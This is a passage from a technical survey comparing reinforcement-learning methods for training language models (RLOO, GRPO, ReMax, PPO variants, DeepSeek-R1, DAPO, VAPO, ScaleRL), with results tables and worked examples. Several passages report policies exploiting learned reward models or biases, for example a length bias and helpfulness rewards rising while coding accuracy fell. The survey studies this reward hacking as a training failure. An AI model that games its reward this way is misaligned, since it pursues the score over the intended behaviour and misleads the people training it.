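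RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, generates $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Ahmadian and colleagues took this estimator from earlier work and applied it to RLHF. It uses its samples more fully than ReMax does, because it trains on every response and also uses each one to compute the baseline for the others.

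GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipped ratio but compares each response with the average of the whole group, including itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three answers from each answer's reward. That average is 1/3 for a correct answer and 2/3 for a wrong one, so the advantages are +2/3 and −2/3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both are 1/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. ReMax subtracts the reward of the greedy answer. If the greedy answer is correct, correct samples get an advantage of 0 and wrong ones get −1. If it is wrong, correct samples get +1 and wrong ones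 get 0.

RLOO and GRPO differ here only in scale, which matters when a batch contains many prompts. With rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO's advantages are still +1 and −1, while RLOO's shrink to about ±0.007. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, warn that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can give too much weight to groups that provide little learning signal. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

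When all the answers in a group have the same reward, both methods give each answer an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is rare with the finely graded scores of a reward model but common with right-or-wrong rewards. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, about two thirds of groups of four answers will be all right or all wrong.

### Results without a value model

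Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's HH dialogues, and Llama 7B on the dialogues only. GPT-4 compared the results with the reference summaries or with the preferred responses in the dataset. These are the win rates in percent:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
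| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The "vanilla policy gradient" method keeps the value model but uses it only as a baseline, with λ at 1 and no clipping. It beat PPO by 3 to 20 points. Replacing the learned baseline with a running average of all rewards added another 0.3 to 3 points. The value model was therefore not worth keeping, but much of PPO's deficit came from clipping and its lower λ. RLOO's baseline, computed separately for each prompt, brought a further gain.

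Two tests on Llama support this reading. Ahmadian and colleagues tried λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. They also turned off clipping, PPO's best-known safeguard, and the reward either improved slightly or stayed the same. The policy changed so slowly that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in an average batch, on every dataset and model.

The PPO baseline looks weak. On dialogue, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. Its win rate was 32%, while every other method passed 50%, which suggests that something went wrong with the run. RLOO's lead of 2 to 11 points over DPO, with four responses per prompt, is therefore more informative than its 32-point lead over PPO. Dropping the value model wasn't enough by itself to beat DPO, since REINFORCE with a running average lost to DPO on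 both dialogue tests.

Li and colleagues had a stronger PPO model. They trained Llama 2 7B on the HH data and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 805 other prompts with those of the fine-tuned model they started from. DPO won 68.3% of the time, PPO 78.3% and ReMax 81.4%. With this many prompts, ReMax's 3-point lead over PPO could be chance, but PPO's 10-point lead over DPO probably isn't. Starting ReMax from the DPO model raised its win rate to 84.7%, so the two methods can complement each other.

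ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO, close to the 44% saving expected from removing the value model in the 16-byte count. On four 80 GB GPUs, PPO ran only after the researchers moved its optimizer states to CPU memory. One pass over the data took 2.9 hours with this PPO setup, 1.8 hours with ReMax and 1.4 hours with DPO.

Whether ReMax is faster than PPO depends on the software. ReMax generates twice as many responses but trains one model instead of two, so it is faster only if a training pass takes longer than generating a response. That was true in this set-up. But when the OpenRLHF developers timed DeepSpeed-Chat at 7 billion parameters, generation took 590 seconds and training both models took 126. ReMax would have doubled the generation time and halved the training time, making it about 70% slower than PPO on those two steps combined.

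None of these baselines prevents reward over-optimization. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model with ReMax against a public reward model. With 20,000 prompts from one source, its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 92.78% to 94.78%, but with 40,000 it fell to 92.80%. With each of two other prompt sources, performance also declined as the number of prompts grew. Any slowdown late in training was too weak to prevent these declines.

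### Credit for individual steps

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. If a model makes a false start on a mathematics problem, corrects itself and gets the right answer, they make the false start more likely too. Other samples should eventually correct this, but the longer the response, the more irrelevant tokens share the credit. A value model should be able to assign credit more precisely. For example, if the chance of success rises from 30% to 90% at one step and stays there, only that step should get credit.

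In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested whether PPO's value models could recognize such steps, using DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on two sets of mathematics problems. They searched widely for good PPO settings and adopted the known implementation details. Their value models were good by the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90% of the variance in outcomes.

The researchers then checked the 7-billion-parameter value model's predictions directly. They had the policy write 256 continuations from each intermediate step in a solution, and used the share that reached the right answer as the true value. Even late in training, only about 65% of the predictions were within 0.05 of that value. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the value model picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of the run. Its errors also grew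 towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that early steps resemble the training data, so the model can rely on memory there.

A value model can do well on the usual test, explained variance, without tracking how value changes within a response, because problems differ so much in difficulty. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A value model that has learned only which problems are easy explains 81% of the variance in outcomes, even though it assigns the same value to every step of a response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this "Value Flattening" and reports that PPO's value models distinguish between responses but miss changes in value within one.

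VinePPO replaces the value model with extra sampling. At each step, the policy generates nine extra continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value. This works because a language model can resume from any point in a text, whereas a robot can't easily return to an earlier position. VinePPO outperformed PPO, RLOO and GRPO on both sets of problems. Each round took up to twice as long as PPO's with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller.

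The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, so better estimates must have caused the improvement. This is good evidence that assigning credit to individual steps helps on reasoning problems. It is also evidence against PPO's value model as people normally trained it, even when a team had tuned it carefully.

### Starting weights and λ in long responses

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced part of the trouble to two standard settings. In long chain of thought (long CoT), a model works through a problem at length before answering. With the standard settings, their PPO runs got worse almost immediately and the responses became much shorter, although the reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

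One cause was starting the value model as a copy of the reward model, which Huang and colleagues, Dubois and colleagues and OpenRLHF had all recommended. A reward model tends to give unfinished responses lower scores the more incomplete they are. Used as a value model, it predicts higher and higher values as a response goes on, whatever the response contains. PPO treats each rise as a sign that the last token was a good one. These errors accumulate most in the advantages of early tokens, and the policy learned to write less. (This might also explain the 17-token answers of Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO model, but that is a guess.)

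The other cause was $\lambda=0.95$. PPO often uses the same $\lambda$ to build the value model's targets, so the final reward has a weight of $0.95^n$ in the target for a token $n$ places earlier. A thousand tokens from the end, that weight is about $5\times10^{-23}$, so the value model learns about early tokens almost entirely from its own later predictions, including their errors.

Both remedies are simple. Yuan and colleagues first train the value model on responses from a fixed policy until its predictions settle, and they set λ to 1 for the value model while leaving it at 0.95 for the policy. Together, these raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. PPO-max had already trained the value model alone for a period, so the first remedy was partly known in 2023.

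Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use any value function without adding bias. This is true of the prediction used as a baseline, but when λ is 0.95, later predictions also enter the advantage, and their errors don't cancel. The paper's own diagnosis depends on this bias, because without it a badly initialized value model could not have skewed the policy's updates so consistently.

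Later papers on improving value models differ on how much remains to be fixed. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopts both of these remedies for training the value model and finds them insufficient. It proposes a value model that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the value model information that is unavailable to the policy, including details of the other responses in a group.

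*Unlocking the Critic* (2026), however, calls the instability of value models "an optimization artifact". Its experiment froze a value model from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics and used the model's calibrated predictions as the only reward for further training. The value model had evidently learned something useful. But when its raw score was the reward, the policy first improved on ordinary PPO and then lost the gain by exploiting a length-related bias.

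### Batch size and response length

Most of these studies compare methods at a single batch size, which may explain some of their disagreements. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the number of responses per update. They used the same policy objective for both methods, so only the advantages differed.

Their analysis uses two numbers for each method. The first, $c$, measures how closely the average gradient points in the true direction, where 1 is perfect. The second, $\nu$, measures the noise. With $B$ responses per update, the expected match between the estimated and true directions is roughly

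$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$ because its value model reduces noise but introduces errors, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 64 responses, PPO scores 0.50 and GRPO 0.25. They are equal at 1,500 responses, and at 4,096 PPO scores 0.79 and GRPO 0.90. GRPO overtakes PPO because a larger batch averages out noise but doesn't correct the value model's errors.

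In experiments on mathematics problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, PPO generally led at small batch sizes. GRPO matched the version of PPO that relied least on its value model from 256 responses per update, and outperformed the version that relied on it most from about 1,000. When models worked in a computer terminal, with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, GRPO caught up with PPO only at about 2,000 responses, the largest batch tested. The terminal experiment used one training seed per setting.

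PPO can also spread a batch over more prompts, since it needs only one response to each. With 512 responses, it can cover 512 prompts, while GRPO with groups of 16 covers 32. This matters more when each response takes a lot of time and computation to generate. Wei and colleagues estimated that a value model was worth its extra computation at small training budgets, but that GRPO needed less computation once the two methods performed equally well.

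These were much better value models than PPO users had in 2023. Wei and colleagues trained them in advance for the mathematics runs and gave them the reference answer and a solution. Their results therefore show what a value model can contribute under good conditions.

Response length partly explains why the studies disagree. The dialogue answers from Ahmadian et al.'s RLOO models averaged about 60 tokens, which leaves little credit to distribute and little room for noise to build up. Yuan et al. and Kazemnejad et al. studied multi-step reasoning. A value model was probably unnecessary for the chat and summarization models of 2023, but an accurate one may be worth having for long tasks.

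### How much of the instability was inherent

Later work supports Rafailov and colleagues' claim that a value model is hard to train. Kazemnejad and colleagues' value models were poor even after careful tuning, and researchers were still proposing fixes in 2026. But the success of ReMax and RLOO shows that one or more extra responses can provide a usable baseline. The difficulty of training a value model is therefore a reason to remove it, but not to give up online training.

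Some of PPO's instability also came from defaults that suited other problems. The usual λ comes from robotics and video games, where rewards accumulate over an episode. Copying the reward model into the value model seemed natural because both produce a score. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, correcting these choices made PPO work without changing its basic design. By 2026 large organizations could also get the necessary hardware. *S3AC* (2026) reports training a policy together with a value model at 397 billion parameters. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) nevertheless reports that methods without a value model had become the default for language models because they matched or exceeded PPO in practice and needed considerably fewer computing resources.

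ReMax, RLOO and GRPO remove the value model, but they would probably not have prevented the collapses that Huang and colleagues saw at 1 billion parameters, because they would have trained on the same misleading reward scores.

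## Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models as a test

If online reinforcement learning were inherently too unstable for language models, longer and larger runs should have made the instability worse. Such runs became routine from late 2024, when laboratories began training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its successor, o3, used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1 did.

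Most of this training uses verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code on test cases. A correct response typically earns 1 and any other response 0, so the training does not need a learned reward model. Xu and colleagues had already used test cases this way, on a much smaller scale, in their 2024 comparison of PPO and DPO.

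### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek did the run that made the approach widely known. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes applying GRPO to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first. Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, so the model learned from about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 updates. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format.

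The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Training took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $202,000 at the paper's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is about 140 times as many GPU-hours as Nvidia's 2023 PPO run, and would take nearly a year and a half on an eight-GPU machine. But Khatri and colleagues estimate that it was only 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

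DeepSeek also loosened both limits that PPO users had relied on in 2023. The KL coefficient was 0.001, where 0.05 had been common, and every 400 updates the current policy became the new reference model. When the team later trained the full DeepSeek-R1, they set the clipping range $\epsilon$ to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. The probability ratio could then rise to 11 before clipping took effect, and the lower limit of −9 could never apply because the ratio is never negative. The team found that a small range removed the gradient for too many tokens, but warned that a large one can cause instability.

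### Results from the same 32-billion-parameter model

Several teams started from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and reported scores on the same AIME problems. DeepSeek used its own method. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, used PPO. Two more teams, both led from ByteDance, developed a modified GRPO in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and a modified PPO in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

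| Run | Source of the baseline | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, tested in *VAPO* | Value model, λ = 0.95 | 5 |
| Ordinary GRPO, tested in *DAPO* | Group average | 30 |
| DeepSeek's GRPO run | Group average | 47 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Value model, λ = 1 | 48.1 |
| DAPO | Group average | 50 |
| VAPO | Value model, repaired | 60.4 |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the three scores between 47 and 50 are practically equal. The teams also used different training problems and sampling settings. The large gaps are harder to explain in these ways, especially the gap between the two PPO runs, since each team called its run "vanilla" PPO.

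### Why plain PPO scored 48 in one run and 5 in another

Hu and colleagues set $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. They started both the policy and the value model from the pretrained Qwen model, with a new output layer for the value model. Training was stable for models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the failed ByteDance run, the value model started as a copy of a reward model and $\lambda$ was 0.95. Yuan and colleagues had already blamed these two defaults for PPO's collapse on long responses. The policy's responses shortened drastically until it answered without any reasoning.

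Other researchers isolated the effect of λ. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$ and nearly matched it at $\lambda=1$. When Hu and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.95 in their own set-up, the reward rose more slowly and response length became erratic. Setting λ to 0.95, the value in most open implementations, was therefore enough to make PPO look like a bad algorithm for this task.

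However, Open-Reasoner-Zero uses little of what distinguishes PPO from simpler methods. With $\lambda=1$, it uses the value model only as a baseline, and clipping has no effect because the policy is updated only once per batch. This makes it almost exactly the "vanilla policy gradient" that beat PPO in the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, although it updates the value model 12 times per batch.

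The paper's run reportedly needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each step used 8,192 responses, compared with 512 per update in DeepSeek's run. If a step means a policy update in both runs, the paper's run used about 1.6 times as many responses as DeepSeek's. Neither paper gives the GPU-hours for its 32B run.

VAPO keeps more of PPO's machinery and repairs the value model with the two remedies from Yuan and colleagues, training it in advance and setting its λ to 1. It also makes the policy's λ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

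$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

The weights in the advantage formula add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. At a fixed λ of 0.95 this sum is 20, so each advantage depends mainly on the next 20 or so tokens, however long the response is. The new rule sets λ so that the sum is 5% of the response's length. For a response of 1,000 tokens, λ is 0.98 and each advantage depends mainly on the next 50 or so tokens. For one of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998 and that number rises to about 500.

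The researchers removed each of VAPO's seven changes in turn:

| Change removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Training the value model in advance | 11 |
| Separate λ for the value model | 33 |
| λ that depends on length | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Several responses to each prompt | 55 |

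The three most damaging removals all concern the value model or how the policy uses it. The losses from all the removals add up to 123 points, more than twice VAPO's gain over ordinary PPO, so the changes evidently depend on one another. Three runs all reached 60 to 61 points and none crashed, which is better evidence of stability than most PPO papers of 2023 offered. A well-trained value model beat DAPO's group average by 10 points here, though the team that built VAPO ran the comparison.

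### Predicting a long run from a short one

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model, to find out how results depend on compute. They describe the share of held-out problems a model solves after $C$ GPU-hours as

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve.

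An invented example shows why the ceiling matters. Two recipes both start at 0.20 and have $B=1$. The faster one has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slower one has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the faster recipe leads by 0.35 to 0.30. They tie at 5,000, and by 10,000 the slower recipe leads by 0.51 to 0.47. A group limited to test runs of 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the faster recipe, even though it does worse in runs longer than 5,000.

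In the experiments, most of the familiar adjustments, including those to advantage normalization, loss averaging and the order of problems, changed the speed of learning but hardly changed the performance ceiling. Changing the loss function did raise the ceiling. So did computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger gain than most changes to the algorithm produced.

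The combined recipe, ScaleRL, ran for 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8B model, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This is an advance over 2023, when a team could rarely tell beforehand whether a run was worth finishing. But the curves start only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, and the longest forecast for the 8B model covered a single doubling of compute. Khatri and colleagues also started from a form of GRPO, so their results don't show how a value model would affect the ceiling.

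By October 2026, the sigmoid had proved hard to use with smaller compute budgets. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears far beyond the compute that most groups have. Several teams therefore use a simpler law in which every doubling of compute gives the same gain. Both laws fitted completed training well and gave reliable forecasts in mathematics up to twice the compute used for fitting. Forecasts for programming and planning were less reliable because training was noisier.

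Among the other runs of 2026, *S3AC* used a larger model than Khatri and colleagues had, and Wei and colleagues used longer contexts.

### Four models in memory

Reasoning runs mostly avoided this problem by dropping models. A verifiable reward removes the reward model, GRPO removes the value model, and training without a KL penalty removes the reference model. By the earlier count for 7 billion parameters, these designs would need:

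| Design | Models | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| PPO in 2023 | Policy, value model, reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Policy, value model | 224 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Policy, reference model | 126 GB |
| DAPO | Policy | 112 GB |

DAPO needs no more memory for its models than supervised fine-tuning does, though the verifiable reward accounts for only 14 GB of the saving.

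DeepSeek's system frees GPU memory by moving each of the remaining models to main memory, or even to disk, as soon as its phase of the work is over. But long responses need more memory during generation. At Llama 7B's cache size per token, the cache for a single response of 32,768 tokens would take up about 17 GB, more than the model's 16-bit weights. DeepSeek-V3 and other newer models use forms of attention that need a much smaller cache.

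### Undocumented details and sensitive settings

In March 2025, the DAPO team reported trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results, a complaint similar to those made about PPO in 2023. Their first attempt with GRPO scored 30, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported, and they suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. They listed other groups that had run into similar trouble. GRPO drops PPO's value model, but that had not made it easy to reproduce.

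They closed the gap by adding techniques one after another:

| Technique added | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for very long responses | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 42 |
| Replace prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Some of the new details addressed old problems. Huang and colleagues gave unfinished responses a fixed penalty, which is sensible for summaries. But a long mathematical argument may be sound when it reaches the length limit, and penalizing it trains the policy against sound reasoning. DAPO's penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

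Weighting all tokens equally also corrects a subtler fault, the underweighting of tokens in long responses. If a program first averages the loss within each response, a token in a 100-token response counts 100 times as much as one in a 10,000-token response. Training then corrects long stretches of gibberish too little and gives long stretches of good reasoning too little credit.

Publishing code solved much of this for later users, as it had for PPO. DAPO is built on verl, and its code and data are public. Open-Reasoner-Zero's code extends OpenRLHF. A newcomer in 2026 can start from working recipes, though each new task may need further changes.

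Settings also remain a problem. Open-Reasoner-Zero avoids several choices by fixing γ and λ at 1 and removing β, but DAPO adds others, including a second clipping limit and the length at which penalties begin. *DAPO* also warns that small changes in data or settings can "amplify through iterative reinforcement learning processes". Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that many choices matter less with a large training budget, because most of them affect only the speed of learning. They still matter to a small group that can't train to the plateau, because speed largely determines its result.

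### Reward-model upkeep

DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning because policies learned to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take substantial compute and complicate the whole process. It used verifiable rewards instead, which avoided the work of keeping a reward model current but did not make that work easier. DeepSeek had thousands of GPUs, yet it objected to reward models for the same reasons as academics in 2023.

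Checking answers also takes preparation. The DAPO team rewrote its problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a simple program can check reliably. In one example, the original answer was $11-2\sqrt{6}$. The new version states that the answer has the form $k-m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k+m+n$, which is 19. This check can still accept a wrong answer, since $10-3\sqrt{6}$ also gives 19. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their checker couldn't grade them reliably.

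The problem set can also become less useful as the policy improves, because the policy solves more of the problems on every attempt, and GRPO gets no training signal from those. DAPO keeps sampling until each batch contains only problems with both correct and incorrect answers, which accounted for 8 of the 20 points it gained. Hu and colleagues collected about 13,000 problems that their model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and used them for the last 100 steps of training. Updating the problem set this way takes more computation but no human annotators.

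### Instabilities that remained

Long runs are now common, but they stay stable only with active precautions. Some designs that Khatri and colleagues tested became unstable beyond 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, which is longer than a university group would have run them, so the team limited its first comparisons to that range.

The DAPO paper reports entropy collapse with both PPO and GRPO. The policy concentrates its probability on so few tokens that it writes nearly the same response every time and stops finding new ways to solve a problem. The standard clip contributes to this by limiting how much the probability of an unlikely token can rise. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1.

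The team's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. If the clip held exactly, a token would need at least 22 batches to go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit, and 16 under the new one. Adding Clip-Higher in DAPO raised the score by 2 points, but removing it from VAPO lowered the score by 14, so its benefit depends heavily on the rest of the training method.

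CISPO, the loss that Khatri and colleagues chose for ScaleRL, goes further by capping the ratio, using it only as a weight, and keeping the gradient that PPO would drop. For example, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5 would contribute no gradient to an ordinary PPO update, but in CISPO with a cap of 2 it would contribute with a weight of 1.5. Clip-Higher, CISPO and DeepSeek's very wide clipping range all weaken the safeguard that gave PPO its reputation for stability.

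Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, add a difficulty that few people faced in 2023. They send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts are selected, and with them the token's probability, so the probabilities computed by the inference engine and the trainer may differ more than they would with an ordinary model. *DeepSeek-R1* credits one of its authors with work on the stability of reinforcement learning for these models.

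Two changes that Khatri and colleagues tested should help here. The first is a 32-bit final layer, though it can't correct a different choice of experts earlier in the network. The second is GSPO, a loss that uses one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token, so a single oddly routed token isn't clipped or boosted by itself. Their full recipe, with CISPO, also trained a mixture-of-experts version of Llama 4 for about 45,000 GPU-hours, and progress stayed predictable. Such models can therefore be trained at scale, but they are more sensitive to numerical errors.

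Training can also still fail silently. The DAPO team found that the final reward on the training problems often had little relation to accuracy on other problems, because the policy had overfitted. A rising reward curve could therefore mislead even though the reward was accurate this time. The team instead monitored response length, entropy and validation accuracy, much as Zheng and colleagues had recommended monitoring length, perplexity and KL divergence for PPO.

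### Online training on open-ended preferences

DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The researchers therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages, two of them with reinforcement learning. The final stage combined verifiable rewards for reasoning with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which is closer to what people wanted from RLHF in 2023.

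To train the helpfulness reward model, they had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses, four times each and in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favor long ones. These are the scores after each stage:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
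| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning, rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with learned rewards added | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use GPT-4 to judge open-ended answers. Reinforcement learning on reasoning barely improved the AlpacaEval score and lowered the Arena-Hard score. Adding learned rewards raised the two scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points without hurting mathematics performance. So online training with a learned reward worked on a very large model, with far larger gains than the point or so that separated PPO from DPO in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues.

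Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from the choice of judge. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so the reward model learned a standard similar to the test's. Human votes on Chatbot Arena are a better check. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place with o1 and a Gemini model in the site's style-controlled ranking, though those votes reflect all four stages of training.

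Longer training on preference rewards also led the policy to exploit the reward model, a familiar problem with learned rewards, so the researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. In one run they plotted, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Those 400 steps were the part of DeepSeek-R1's training that most resembled RLHF, and if the batch size stayed at 512, they were no longer than an ordinary PPO run. They would have covered about 205,000 responses, a fifth of the number in the summarization run by Huang and colleagues.

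A later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that learned preference rewards were feasible in this stage only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's stage-by-stage scores can't confirm it, since the company didn't report a run with the stages in another order. It also didn't report a version that used DPO for the final stage, so the gains don't show that online training was necessary.

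### How far the results apply to 2023

The biggest difference between these runs and the RLHF of 2023 is the reward. Unlike a learned reward model, a program that checks mathematical answers is nearly always right, however far the policy has moved. Hu and colleagues could drop the KL penalty and get better results. With a learned reward, dropping the penalty would remove the main protection against over-optimization. The success of the reasoning runs is good evidence that online updates can be stable, but much weaker evidence that PPO would have been stable with the reward models of 2023.

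The pretrained models were also stronger. With a right-or-wrong reward, a policy learns only if some of its attempts succeed. DeepSeek's model started at 15.6% on the AIME. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 93% of the time. At 1% accuracy, that would fall to 15%. DeepSeek's researchers think their pretrained model could already propose plausible solutions because its training text contained so much mathematics and code, along with web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. This supports Ahmadian and colleagues' view that a strong starting model makes reinforcement learning easier, but it also means the same algorithm might have failed on the models available to academics in 2023.

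Compute budgets differed even more. DeepSeek could test its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model before using 512 GPUs for the main run. Khatri and colleagues could use 16,000 GPU-hours to test the effect of removing one component, and they write that dependence on such experiments "sidelines most of the academic community". A method that is dependable after that much testing may still be a poor choice for someone who has enough compute for only three runs.

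Finally, few of the successful runs used the 2023 form of PPO. DeepSeek-R1, DAPO and ScaleRL have no value model, and Open-Reasoner-Zero has one but doesn't use clipping or a KL penalty. VAPO is the closest to the 2023 form, but it needed seven changes. In the VAPO experiments, PPO with the old defaults scored 5 despite a strong model, modern software and an accurate reward.
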